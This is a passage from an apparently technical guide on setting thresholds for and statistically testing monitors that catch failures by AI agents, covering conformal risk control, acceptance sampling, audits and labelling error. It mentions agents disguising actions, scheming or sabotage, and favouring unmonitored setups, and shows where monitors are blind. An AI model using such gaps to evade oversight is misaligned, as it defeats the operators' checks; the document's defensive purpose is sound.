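With 59 positives and a limit of 5%, the monitor can miss two, because (2 + 1)/(59 + 1) is exactly 5%, so the operator sets the threshold just below the third-lowest score.

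The added 1 in the numerator stands for the next failure, which might also be a miss. Suppose the next failure and the 59 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. The next failure's score is then equally likely to take any of the 60 places in the ranking. The monitor misses this failure only if its score is among the lowest three, which has a probability of 3/60, or 5%.

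The positives must be comparable to the failures the monitor must detect, and they must be counted in the right unit. Ten attempts at the same task, or ten flagged steps in one session, are not ten independent positives. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows how much the unit can matter for agents. One way to keep the share of unsafe sessions below 5% is to divide that limit by the number of steps. For a session of 200 steps, the miss rate per step could then be at most 0.025%, and the conformal rule would need at least 3,999 labelled positives. Calibrating on whole sessions instead of steps avoids dividing the limit.

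*CORA* (2026) applies the same rule to agents that operate phone apps, but it limits harmful actions that are carried out as a share of all actions, rather than of harmful actions alone. On the example service, where only 0.01% of sessions are failures, a monitor that never flagged anything would meet a 1% limit on that share. To limit the miss rate, the operator must calibrate on positives only.

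Conformal risk control limits only one type of error, and the rate of the other depends on the quality of the monitor. In Sandireddy's tests, a 5% limit on misses produced false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of images without fire or smoke. A 1% limit raised the false-alarm rate to between 6.7% and 21.9%, because the threshold had to drop far enough to catch tiny fires and faint plumes. The example service would also have to check its chosen threshold against the 0.1% limit on false alarms.

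The operator could instead set the threshold from harmless sessions, which are plentiful. The same rule then requires at least 999 of them for a false-alarm limit of 0.1%. The operator would still have to measure the miss rate at that threshold, but wouldn't have to use any of its scarce failures to choose the threshold.

### What the average leaves open

The 5% in this guarantee is an average over both the new case and the labelled cases the operator happened to collect. If many operators each collected 59 positives and followed the rule, their monitors would miss 5% of new failures on average. With continuous scores, each operator's threshold would still have about a 43% chance of a true miss rate above 5%, and about a 6% chance of one above 10%.

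More calibration data narrows the spread. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a system that marks polyps in medical images, with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded 10%. With 4,000 images in a different task, the standard deviation was 0.52 points.

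Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, used the method to decide which of a model's answers to mathematics problems to submit. With 300 calibration problems and a 6.5% limit on wrong submissions, the rule allowed 18 wrong submissions. The error rate on new problems met the target in 28 of 36 combinations of model, length limit and error limit. This is consistent with a guarantee that holds on average, but an operator using one of the other eight combinations would have exceeded the target error rate.

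The average miss rate also combines all types of positives. At a 5% limit, Sandireddy's two detectors missed 8.2% and 8.6% of images that showed only smoke, but met the overall limit because they missed fewer than 1% of images with both fire and smoke. This is a serious weakness in an early-warning system, since faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire.

All of these guarantees also depend on new cases being exchangeable with the labelled ones, so they can fail under distribution shift.

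### Learn then Test

The example service's acceptance criterion requires 95% confidence that its own monitor meets the limit, and an average over hypothetical operators doesn't provide that. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, offer a method that does. It treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
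2. For each, assume that its true miss rate is above the limit.
3. Calculate a p-value, a bound on the probability of seeing so few misses if that assumption were true.
4. Keep the thresholds whose p-values are small enough to reject the assumption, after allowing for the number of tests.

At a 95% confidence level, there is at most a 5% chance that any of the surviving thresholds breaks the limit. The operator can then choose any of them, such as the one with the fewest false alarms.

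Testing many thresholds gives a bad one more chances to pass by luck. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of accepting a bad threshold by the number of candidates. With ten candidates and a 5% limit on misses, a threshold would need at least 104 positives without a miss to pass. Fixed-sequence testing is less demanding. The operator starts with the lowest, most cautious threshold and moves up, stopping at the first that fails. Each test can use the full 5% chance because the operator fixed the order in advance.

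Greater confidence still means allowing fewer misses. With 59 positives and a 5% limit, conformal risk control allows two misses, while Learn then Test with a fixed sequence and exact binomial p-values allows none. With 300 positives, they allow 14 and 8 respectively. To allow fewer misses, the operator has to use a lower threshold and accept more false alarms, unless it can collect more labelled failures.

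Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared the average guarantee with a closely related high-confidence guarantee. They monitored both mathematics solutions and conversations in which testers tried to elicit harmful answers, setting each threshold to limit false alarms over whole outputs. Both methods kept false alarms within their limits, and monitors using the average guarantee caught more of the wrong mathematics solutions. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of guarantee. With a false-alarm limit near 30%, monitors that used a separate model to check each step caught over 90% of wrong solutions from one small model, while monitors that used the small model's own token probabilities caught about half.

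Learn then Test also works for losses that can rise and fall as the threshold changes, such as the share of flags that are false. Raising the threshold may remove more real failures than false alarms from the flagged set, which can increase that share. The original conformal method can fail badly for such losses, although *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends it to them. Learn then Test also handles several limits and several thresholds together, so an operator could use it to tune both stages of a cascade against separate limits on misses and false alarms.

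### Too few labelled cases

Conformal risk control requires a minimum number of positives. Even if the monitor misses none of the *n* positives, the calculated miss rate is still 1/(*n* + 1). If the limit is lower than that, the only valid rule is to flag everything. A 5% limit therefore requires at least 19 positives, a 1% limit 99, and a 0.1% limit 999.

Ray ran into this floor when testing 23 models as judges of whether an instruction was an attack. Ray split the test set's 35 attacks into halves, one for choosing the threshold and one for testing it. With 17 or 18 attacks to calibrate on, the floor was above 5%, so under a 5% limit on the miss rate every judge blocked everything. At 10%, a threshold was possible, but it had to be below the lowest attack score. One judge then missed only 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of legitimate requests. A low measured miss rate in this situation reflects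 the shortage of data more than the judge's ability.

High-confidence methods have a higher minimum number of cases. For thresholds set from harmless cases, Gao gives this minimum as log *δ* / log(1 − *α*) independent cases, where *α* is the false-alarm limit and 1 − *δ* is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, a 5% limit requires 59 cases, and the example service's 0.1% limit requires 2,995. In a test on agents that use a customer-management program, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to certify even a 10% limit, so the procedure returned no threshold. Without that safeguard, the probe would have raised no alarms and appeared to have a perfect false-alarm rate.

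For the example service, collecting the minimum of 19 failures should take only a few days if reviewers can find them. The limit on failures that destroy data is harder to calibrate because only 10 of those occur each month, so the operator would need about two months' worth just to reach the minimum.

### Thresholds for each slice

An operator can apply the conformal rule separately to each slice, as long as each has enough labelled cases. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, tried this on the arguments of agents' tool calls. They sorted arguments by role, such as target, credential, command or content, and gave each role its own threshold and limit. Text from an incoming email may reasonably influence the body of a reply, for example, but it should not determine the recipient of a payment. The monitor scored each argument by how much more closely it resembled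 untrusted text than it resembled the user's request.

A single limit on the overall violation rate can hide failures in a rare role. If a role accounts for a fraction *p* of all arguments, an overall limit of *α* allows a violation rate of up to *α*/*p* within that role. Targets were about 12% of arguments in the tests, so an overall limit of 1% could permit violations in roughly 8% of targets. In one experiment with an overall limit of 10%, the measured violation rate was only 2.9%, but the monitor let through every attacked target.

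Role-specific thresholds kept target violations between 0% and 0.3% across six models, against a limit of 1%. Each model had 145 to 531 targets for calibration, enough to put the floor below 1%. But no data split contained more than 22 credentials, and their average floor ranged from 6.7% to 63.6% depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands to get the floor below 1%, but the resulting guarantee covers only the pool. Credentials could still exceed the limit if lower violation rates for targets and commands offset theirs, which separate thresholds were meant to prevent.

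The stricter control also reduced task completion. When the system rejected flagged calls, agents completed 9.9% of tasks under this control, compared with 27.4% under a single overall limit and 35.1% with no defence. The stricter control also intervened on 30.6% of harmless arguments. These figures come from replaying recorded sessions, so they don't show whether an agent could have found another way to finish its task. The score was also fairly weak, with an AUC of 0.71 for targets, and a better one should reduce both problems.

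The guarantee has two weaknesses in service. First, several arguments of the same role can come from one session, which makes the number of independent cases smaller than it appears. Rahman and colleagues suggest using one argument per session where this happens. Second, their main limit applies to all arguments in a role, attacked or not. About 85% to 94% of the test cases for targets contained attacks, but if only 1% of targets were attacked, a monitor that allowed every attack would meet a 1% limit. Calibrating on attacked arguments alone avoids this problem but requires more attacks.

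### Keeping the data apart

The operator needs separate labelled cases for training the monitor, choosing the threshold and testing the result. A monitor's scores usually separate failures from other cases more clearly in its training data than in new data. If the operator chose the threshold using the training cases, the failures among them would score unusually high, and the threshold would be too high for new failures. Testing on the cases used to choose the threshold would also overstate the monitor's performance, because the operator chose the threshold to work well on those cases.

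Chen and Li used 400 problems for training, 200 for development, 500 for calibration and 500 for testing. For a further check on a second set of problems, they generated every answer before opening the calibration labels and fixed the cutoffs before seeing the test labels. Sandireddy noticed that two of the missed fire images were near-duplicates. A random split can put such a pair on opposite sides, so that the test partly repeats earlier data. Sessions from the same task, customer template or attack campaign should therefore stay on the same side of the split.

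When failures are scarce, this separation leaves few for each purpose. The finding that probes can learn from few positive examples and many harmless ones suggests using fewer failures for training and keeping more for choosing and testing the threshold. If the operator sets the threshold from harmless sessions, nearly all the failures can go to the test. If the monitor fails that test and the operator adjusts the threshold in response, the test cases become calibration data, and the next test needs new cases.

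## Testing a monitor against a fixed limit

An operator that has chosen a threshold still needs evidence that the monitor meets its limits. To test this, the operator collects *n* labelled positives that nobody used to train the monitor or set the threshold, runs the monitor on them, and accepts the monitor if it misses no more than *c* of them. The operator fixes *n* and *c* in advance so that a monitor whose true miss rate is at the limit would rarely pass. Manufacturers have used this procedure, called acceptance sampling, since the 1920s. An inspector draws a sample from a batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items.

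### How many errors to allow

Suppose that a monitor has a true miss rate *p* and the positives are independent draws from one source. The number of misses then has a binomial distribution, and the chance of at most *c* misses is

P(misses ≤ *c*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), for *k* from 0 to *c*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of *n*. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when *p* equals the limit. Monitors with higher miss rates are even less likely to pass.

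If the test allows no misses, the sum reduces to (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives Gao's formula for the minimum number of cases:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − limit).

For a 5% limit, the minimum is 59 positives. To allow one miss, the operator needs 93, and to allow two it needs 124.

The false-alarm test works the same way on harmless cases. For a 0.1% limit, the minimum is again 2,995 cases, which *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) also gives for detectors of AI-written text. With 10,000 cases, the monitor may flag at most 4. The example service needs little human review for this test, because a random sample of 10,000 live sessions would contain only about one failure. Reviewers can therefore treat the unflagged sessions as harmless and check only the few that the monitor flags.

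An operator can also run the calculation in reverse to get an upper bound on the miss rate, called the Clopper-Pearson bound. If a monitor misses *k* of *n* positives, the bound is the miss rate at which it would have exactly a 5% chance of missing *k* or fewer. The monitor passes if its bound is below the limit. A spreadsheet can calculate the bound as the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses the corresponding lower bound for success rates.

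After a test with no misses, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the exact version to tests of whether a model produces harmful answers. If a model gave no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the bound on its rate of harmful answers would still be 0.57%, or about one in 174. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

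A monitor can fail even when its observed miss rate is below the limit. If it misses 2 of 100 positives, the upper bound on its miss rate is 6.2%, so it fails a 5% limit. The gap between the observed rate and the bound narrows slowly as the number of cases grows. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tabulates bounds at 90% confidence, which are less strict. For an observed rate of 10%, the bound is 17.8% with 50 cases, 15.0% with 100 and 13.3% with 200.

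Clopper-Pearson bounds are valid for tests of any size, unlike approximations based on the normal distribution, which become inaccurate when errors are few. They are also somewhat cautious because misses come in whole numbers, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) explains. For example, with 300 positives and a 5% limit, a monitor with a true miss rate of 5% has a 3.4% chance of passing if 8 misses are allowed, but a 6.5% chance if 9 are allowed.

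The conformal rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues allows two misses in 59 because it limits only an average, whereas an acceptance test has to limit the chance of accepting a particular bad monitor. If the test allowed that many misses, a monitor with a true miss rate of 5% would pass 43% of the time. The upper bound on the miss rate after two misses is 10.3%.

### The chance that a good monitor passes

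The 5% risk so far is the risk of accepting a bad monitor. A test can also reject a good one, and small tests do so often. The operating characteristic of a test is its chance of passing a monitor at each true miss rate. For three tests against a 5% limit, it looks like this:

| True miss rate | 0 misses in 59 | At most 2 in 124 | At most 8 in 300 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 74% | 98% | over 99% |
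| 1% | 55% | 87% | over 99% |
| 2% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| 3% | 17% | 28% | 45% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 3.4% |

A monitor that misses only 1% of failures, a fifth of the limit, fails the test with 59 positives nearly half the time. All three tests are about equally likely to reject a monitor at the limit. The extra positives mainly make the operator less likely to reject a good monitor or to quietly retest it until it passes.

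Before choosing a test size, the operator should therefore choose both the limit and the miss rate it expects from a monitor it would be happy to use. If the expected rate is 1%, and the operator wants such a monitor to have at least a 95% chance of passing, the smallest suitable test has 181 positives and allows 4 misses. The example service would need nearly two months to accumulate that many positives, even if it found every failure. The limit needs to be well above the expected miss rate, because no test of a practical size will reliably pass a monitor with a true miss rate of 4.5% against a limit of 5%.

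Showing that a new monitor is better than an old one usually takes far more data than checking either against a limit. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 cases for each monitor.

The example service's monitor has to pass both the miss test and the false-alarm test. If the operator only needs to accept or reject the monitor, each test can use the full 5% chance of error, because a monitor that breaks either limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit. To state both bounds together with 95% confidence, the operator has to divide the 5% between the tests. Dividing it equally would raise the minimum test sizes from 59 to 72 positives and from 2,995 to 3,688 harmless cases. *SafeRestore* (2026), which certifies a system for repairing industrial images against two limits, divides its permitted 10% chance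 of error equally between them. Removing that division lowered its largest bound by only about one percentage point and did not make any failed run pass.

Requiring a monitor to pass both tests makes good monitors less likely to be accepted. A monitor that misses 1% of failures and flags 0.02% of harmless sessions has an 87% chance of passing the test on 124 failures and a 95% chance of passing the test on 10,000 harmless sessions. Its chance of passing both is about 83%.

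### Testing one case at a time

A test with a fixed sample size can waste labelled failures on a monitor that is clearly good or clearly bad. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed a sequential alternative for industrial quality control during the Second World War. After each case, the test compares how well two miss rates fit the results so far, and it stops once the evidence favours one strongly enough.

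Take 1% as the good miss rate and 5% as the bad one, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. The running score starts at zero and changes as follows:

- each catch adds ln(0.99/0.95), or about 0.041
- each miss subtracts ln(0.05/0.01), or about 1.609

The operator accepts the monitor when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.944, and rejects it when the score falls to −2.944. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the general formula for the score.

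A monitor that misses nothing passes after 72 catches. Each miss cancels about 39 catches, so a monitor with one miss needs 111 catches to pass. The test rejects a monitor that misses two of the first 8 cases or three of the first 48. On average, it takes about 110 cases if the true miss rate is 1% and about 80 if it is 5%, compared with 181 for a fixed-size test with similar risks.

The test takes longest when the true rate is near 2.5%, because the results then favour neither hypothesis for long. It has no maximum length, so the operator should set one in advance and reject the monitor if the test hasn't reached a decision by then. This can't increase the risk of accepting a bad monitor, but it makes rejecting a good one somewhat more likely.

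### Stopping when the result looks good

Wald's test allows a decision after every case because its boundaries, unlike the Clopper-Pearson bound, account for repeated looks. Suppose an operator recalculates the Clopper-Pearson bound after each positive and stops as soon as it falls below 5%. A monitor that truly misses 5% of positives would have about a 9% chance of passing within 124 positives and an 11% chance within 153, and it would eventually pass if testing continued without limit.

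The same thing happens less obviously when an operator extends a test that the monitor narrowly failed. A monitor that misses one of its first 59 positives has failed the zero-miss test. If the operator then collects another 34 positives, finds no more misses and reports 1 miss in 93, the monitor has had a second chance to pass that the calculation did not include.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) defends a Bayesian approach. The operator starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each miss rate is, and updates it with the results. The same 93 results produce the same updated distribution, whatever the operator's reason for stopping. However, the conclusion depends on how good the prior is, and an operator whose prior favours its own monitor could reach a favourable conclusion early. The approach also doesn't limit how often a particular bad monitor passes, which an acceptance criterion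 with a confidence level is meant to do.

Other methods keep that limit and still permit repeated looks at the results. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs an upper bound that is valid at every point in a test simultaneously. It bounds a different quantity, the probability that an AI system's next output will contain a kind of failure that the test has not yet revealed. On records of real coding agents, this bound was lower than a standard bound valid for only one look. For a monitor, such a bound could help show whether the test positives include enough kinds of failure, which can't be judged from a count of misses.

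### Repeated attempts and reused cases

The 5% risk applies to one attempt. Suppose that a team builds 20 versions of a monitor, all with a true miss rate of 5%, and tests each on a fresh set of 59 positives. Each has a 4.8% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.048)^20 ≈ 63%.

If the team reports only the successful version, its result looks exactly like that of a monitor that passed on the first attempt.

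The Bonferroni correction, here dividing the permitted risk by 20, solves the problem when the team knows how many versions it will test. Each version would then need to catch 117 positives without a miss. Developers rarely know the number in advance, because they write the next version after seeing the last one fail. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes dividing the permitted risk in proportion to the square of the attempt number, so that the total stays within the budget however many versions follow. With a total risk of 5% and a 5% miss limit, the first version would need to catch 69 positives without a miss and the twentieth would need to catch 185. Lonkar does not allow the attempt count to restart after a rejection or a change of approach.

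Reusing the same positives is worse. If a monitor misses 5 of 59, a developer can read those transcripts, add their wording to the monitor's instructions and run the test again. The monitor may now catch all 59, but its miss rate on new failures may hardly have changed. Lonkar therefore freezes each version before anyone opens the final test set, and recommends logging who saw which results.

These rules require many positives, which are hard to collect when failures are scarce. The example service has 100 failures a month, enough for one test with 59 positives or part of a larger test. A team can use fewer positives by doing most of its comparisons on development data and submitting only the version it expects to pass.

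### Near-duplicate cases

Developers often build test sets by writing a few scenarios and generating variants of each. If a monitor misses one variant, it will probably miss others, so the variants provide less information than the same number of unrelated cases. A standard correction divides the number of cases by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of variants per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a scenario. With 30 scenarios of 10 variants each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 300 cases are therefore worth about 55 independent ones.

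Kaur warns against putting such a number into the Clopper-Pearson formula, because the design effect describes how much an average varies, while the formula requires a real count of independent cases. A beta-binomial model is better because it gives each scenario its own miss rate, with the correlation setting how much those rates vary. Under this model, a monitor that truly misses 5% of cases would pass a test that allows at most 8 misses in 300 about 25% of the time, compared with 3.4% if the cases were independent. To bring this risk back below 5%, the operator would have to allow no more than one miss. The correlation is uncertain, so the operator should estimate it from the results or assume a high value.

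Using one variant from each scenario avoids the problem but leaves only 30 positives, which is too few to test a 5% limit. Adding scenarios helps much more than adding variants. Because of the design effect, even a thousand variants of each scenario would provide less information than 60 independent cases. Live failures can also be related, such as when one faulty tool causes 20 unauthorised actions in an afternoon.

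Kaur's review of published safety tests shows that a report can easily obscure the unit of analysis. Anthropic drew five answers from the Claude 2 model for each of 328 prompts and reported harmful results for 4 of the prompts. This supports a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with harmful results. The share of answers that were harmful matters more to users, but it can't be worked out from the report. None of the nine public documents that Kaur examined gave enough information to account for related cases.

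### Wrong labels

Labelling errors can make a good monitor fail. If 3% of the test cases labelled positive are actually harmless, and the monitor correctly leaves them unflagged, a monitor with a true miss rate of 1% will appear to miss about 4%. If the test allows at most 2 misses in 124 positives, the monitor's chance of passing falls from 87% to about 13%. The operator should therefore have reviewers check every apparent miss under rules written before the test, and the reviewers should not look only for reasons to excuse the monitor.

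Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. Suppose a sample contains 200 real failures and the monitor misses 20 of them. If reviewers also miss 18 of those 20, perhaps because the transcripts look innocent to people and models alike, those 18 aren't counted as failures. The monitor then appears to have missed 2 of 182, or about 1%, and passes the test, although its true miss rate is 10%. Hiding the monitor's verdicts from reviewers keeps them from copying its mistakes, but they can still make the same mistakes independently.

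Operators may use a language model as a judge to label more cases than people can read. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to correct a pass-or-fail test for the judge's errors. If the judge recognises a share *t* of real errors and wrongly reports a share *f* of correct results as errors, the limit on the error rate it reports becomes

*f* + (*t* − *f*) × limit.

If a judge recognises 90% of a monitor's misses and wrongly reports 2% of its catches as misses, a 5% limit on the true miss rate becomes a 6.4% limit on the rate the judge reports. Feng and colleagues estimate these two rates, *t* and *f*, from a small set of human-labelled cases, then make the test stricter to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. They also require the judge to be chosen on separate data, for the same reason that a developer must not tune the monitor on its test data.

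The correction works best with a good judge and a fairly high limit, such as the 25% in Feng and colleagues' simulations. At low limits, the judge's mistakes can outnumber the real errors. If the true miss rate were at a limit of 0.1%, the judge above would report errors in about 2.1% of cases, nearly all of them false. Even at a 5% limit, their formula implies that a monitor with a true miss rate of 1% would be less likely to pass a test using this judge than one using only the small human-labelled set. Their calculations also rely on a normal approximation, which they say may be inaccurate when errors are rare. For the example service, a judge is therefore more useful for finding candidate failures than for deciding the final labels.

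### What a pass means

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the kind of guarantee a learned component can offer as

P(error rate ≤ *ε*) > 1 − *δ*.

For the example service's miss test, *ε* and *δ* are both 5%. The probability describes the procedure over repeated tests, not the chance that a monitor which has passed meets the limit.

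That second probability depends on which monitors people submit. Suppose that nine out of ten have a true miss rate of 5% and the tenth misses 1%. With 59 positives and no allowed misses, the bad monitors make up 44% of those accepted, which is less than their 90% share of submissions but still far more than 5%. With 124 positives and two allowed misses, the share falls to 34% because more of the good monitors pass. An operator therefore has reason to be more sceptical of a monitor that did poorly in development, even after it passes.

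The result also holds only at the tested threshold. If the operator later raises the threshold, the monitor needs a new test for misses. If the operator lowers it, the bound on misses still holds, but the false-alarm result no longer applies.

Finally, the bound applies only to the population the test cases came from. Bensalem and colleagues define the error over the inputs a system receives in operation, but a test measures it over the inputs someone collected. Kaur points out that without an assumption linking the two, even a perfect test result places no upper limit on the error rate in service. Suppose the example service's test included no Turkish sessions, and the monitor misses every failure in Turkish. The monitor could still pass the test without a miss. If Turkish sessions later produced a fifth of the service's failures, the monitor would miss 20 failures a month in that language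 alone, against a tolerance of 5.

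## Estimating misses when failures are rare

Collecting 59 positives may take years of work, even though a monitor can score them in minutes. In the example service, 1 session in 10,000 is a failure, so reviewers labelling randomly chosen sessions would have to read about 590,000 to find 59. At ten minutes each, that would take about 98,000 hours, or a year of full-time work by more than 50 people. A test with 124 positives would require reviewing 1.24 million sessions, more than the service handles in a month.

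Finding failures takes much less reviewing among the sessions the monitor flagged, since about 1 in 12 of them is a real failure. But this review measures only precision, not recall, because every missed failure is among the unflagged sessions. Once the review shows that the monitor caught 95 failures, the operator only has to estimate how many the monitor missed to calculate recall.

### Auditing unflagged traffic

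The operator can estimate that number by taking an audit sample, selecting cases from live traffic by a known random rule and labelling them carefully. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of the month's 998,905 unflagged sessions and find no failures. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 unflagged sessions could still be failures, or about 300 in the whole month. The monitor may therefore have missed 300 failures and caught 95, a miss rate of 76%.

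The bound is this high because the sample is small. An audit of this size would find no misses 95% of the time if the monitor had missed only 5 failures, and 37% of the time if it had missed 100, which is more than half of all failures. A clean result is therefore only weak evidence that the monitor is good.

To show with 95% confidence that the monitor missed at most 5 failures that month, reviewers would have to read about 390,000 unflagged sessions, or 39% of them, without finding a failure. Even a monitor that missed one failure would have a 39% chance of failing this audit, because the sample could include that session.

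Auditors can combine results from several months if the monitor, the agents and the traffic stay much the same. If they audit 10,000 sessions a month for a year and find no misses, the bound falls to about 25 misses a month, or a miss rate of 21%. Auditing a random 5% of unflagged sessions for one month would give a bound of about 60 misses, or 39%, if it also found no misses.

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents and said it could not yet confidently measure false negatives on open-ended real traffic. It also reported no real cases of sabotage or scheming so far. Because the monitor's miss rate is unknown, this could mean that no such cases occurred or that the monitor missed them.

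The audit also has to include sessions that the monitor never scored. OpenAI's monitoring covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from unusual or local setups. If failures were spread evenly, the unmonitored 0.1% would contain only one failure every ten months in the example service. But an agent or user trying to avoid the monitor might prefer the unmonitored setups, so the operator should draw the sample from a record of all sessions rather than from the monitor's log.

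### Errors by the reviewers

Reviewers' mistakes can far outnumber the few real misses. If a reviewer wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless sessions as failures, labelling all the unflagged traffic would produce about 1,000 false misses alongside the 5 real ones. An audit of 10,000 sessions would contain about 10 false misses and probably no real ones. Without correcting for reviewer error, the estimated miss rate would be about 91% for a monitor that misses 5%.

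Subtracting the reviewer's usual error rate doesn't solve the problem. Real misses make up only 0.0005% of unflagged sessions, so the operator would have to know the error rate at least that precisely. Measuring it to within 0.0005 percentage points would take about 150 million labelled harmless sessions.

A second review of every apparent miss is much more practical. If two reviewers each wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless sessions as misses and their errors are independent, they will agree on about one false miss per million harmless sessions. But their errors may be correlated, because both may struggle with the same ambiguous transcripts. For example, a user may have replied "go ahead" without realising that the agent was about to delete a table. A written rule for what counts as authorisation helps with such cases, and sometimes the operator can ask the customer.

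Second reviews remove false misses but don't catch real ones that the first reviewer overlooked. If reviewers recognise only 80% of failures, a clean audit of 10,000 sessions is compatible with about 375 misses rather than 300. The operator can measure the share that reviewers recognise by mixing known failures, unlabelled, into their queue. This may also keep reviewers alert, since someone who has read thousands of harmless transcripts may stop expecting to find anything.

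### Sampling where misses are more likely

Random audits spend most of their labels on sessions that are obviously harmless. The operator can instead sample some sessions more heavily than others and correct for this afterwards. In stratified sampling, it divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and samples from each. In importance sampling, each session's chance of selection depends on how likely it seems to be a miss. In both cases, each miss that reviewers find counts as one divided by its probability of selection:

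estimated misses = Σ (1 ÷ probability of selection), over the misses found.

If reviewers read half of a group, each miss they find counts as two in the estimate. The estimate is correct on average as long as every session has some chance of being selected, even if the operator guesses wrong about where the misses are.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods to estimate a deployed classifier's overall error rate, which includes both misses and false alarms. Their procedure is:

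1. Divide the unlabelled cases into strata, for example by predicted class.
2. Give each stratum a share of the labels in proportion to its size.
3. Within each stratum, favour cases with a higher value of some score that may indicate errors, such as the classifier's uncertainty.
4. Label the selected cases and weight each error to undo the favouring.
5. Average the strata's error rates, weighted by size.

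The tests used six datasets with known labels, so each estimate could be compared with the true error rate. The most relevant is a proprietary dataset of 342,035 cases, of which the classifier got 0.44% wrong. With 500 labels, combining importance sampling and stratification gave a mean squared error 6.3 times smaller than random sampling did. Random sampling would have needed about 3,200 labels to do as well. Importance sampling alone reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 4.2, and stratification alone by a factor of 2.6.

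The combined method isn't always best. With 2,500 labels on the same dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly better, although the difference was within the margin of error. Importance sampling alone also did better on a set of handwritten digits with 80 labels. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro show that the combined method can do worse when the score is a poor guide to errors or the strata don't separate high error rates from low ones. Its main advantage is limiting the damage from a bad score. On breast cancer data with 50 labels, importance sampling alone was slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined method was 1.65 times better. Methods that adjust the sampling as labels arrive did better still on some datasets, but they require labelling in several rounds.

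Errors in all of these datasets were far more common than misses in the example service. Even the 0.44% error rate is almost 900 times the share of the service's unflagged sessions that are failures. If the 6.3-fold gain did carry over, 10,000 labels would be equivalent to about 63,000 random ones, and a random sample of that size would have only about a 27% chance of containing a miss.

There is also a difference between estimating the number of misses and putting an upper bound on it. Suppose the operator spends its 10,000 labels mostly on sessions that scored just below the threshold:

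| Score group | Unflagged sessions | Reviewed | Weight per miss | Misses found | 95% upper bound on misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 2 | about 10 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 0 | about 90 |
| Low | 898,905 | 2,000 | 449 | 0 | about 1,300 |

The estimate is 4 misses, which suggests a miss rate of 4%. But the low-score group alone could contain about 1,300 more, which is over four times the bound from a simple random sample. The estimate is also very sensitive to single findings, since one miss found in the low-score group would have added 449 estimated misses and raised the estimated miss rate to 83%.

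When reviewers find no misses in a group, the upper bound on the number it could still contain is about 3 divided by the share of the group they read. In the worst case, all the misses are in the group with the lowest sampling rate. Sampling every group at the same rate makes that lowest rate as high as possible, so no choice of groups can improve the worst-case bound for a given number of labels.

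The low-score group calls for this caution because it contains the failures that the monitor confidently scored as harmless. A session in which an agent disguises its actions, or fails in a way absent from the training data, may score as low as a harmless one. High-score samples mostly contain near-misses, which are useful for improving the monitor and adjusting the threshold but provide little information about failures the monitor doesn't recognise at all.

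Evidence from outside the monitor can shrink this group. Suppose the operator can tell from permission logs that in 700,000 of the unflagged sessions the agent could only read public data, so it could not have taken a serious unauthorised action. If a random audit of 10,000 of the remaining sessions then found no misses, the upper bound would be about 90 misses instead of 300, and the corresponding miss rate would be just under 50%. The operator could also prioritise sessions followed by a complaint or an unexpected database change, as long as it still samples the others.

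### Comparing two monitors

A second monitor can find some of the failures that the first one missed. It also allows an estimate of how many both missed, using a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to count fish. They mark and release one catch, take another, and see what share of the second catch carries marks. For monitors,

total failures = (caught by the first × caught by the second) ÷ caught by both.

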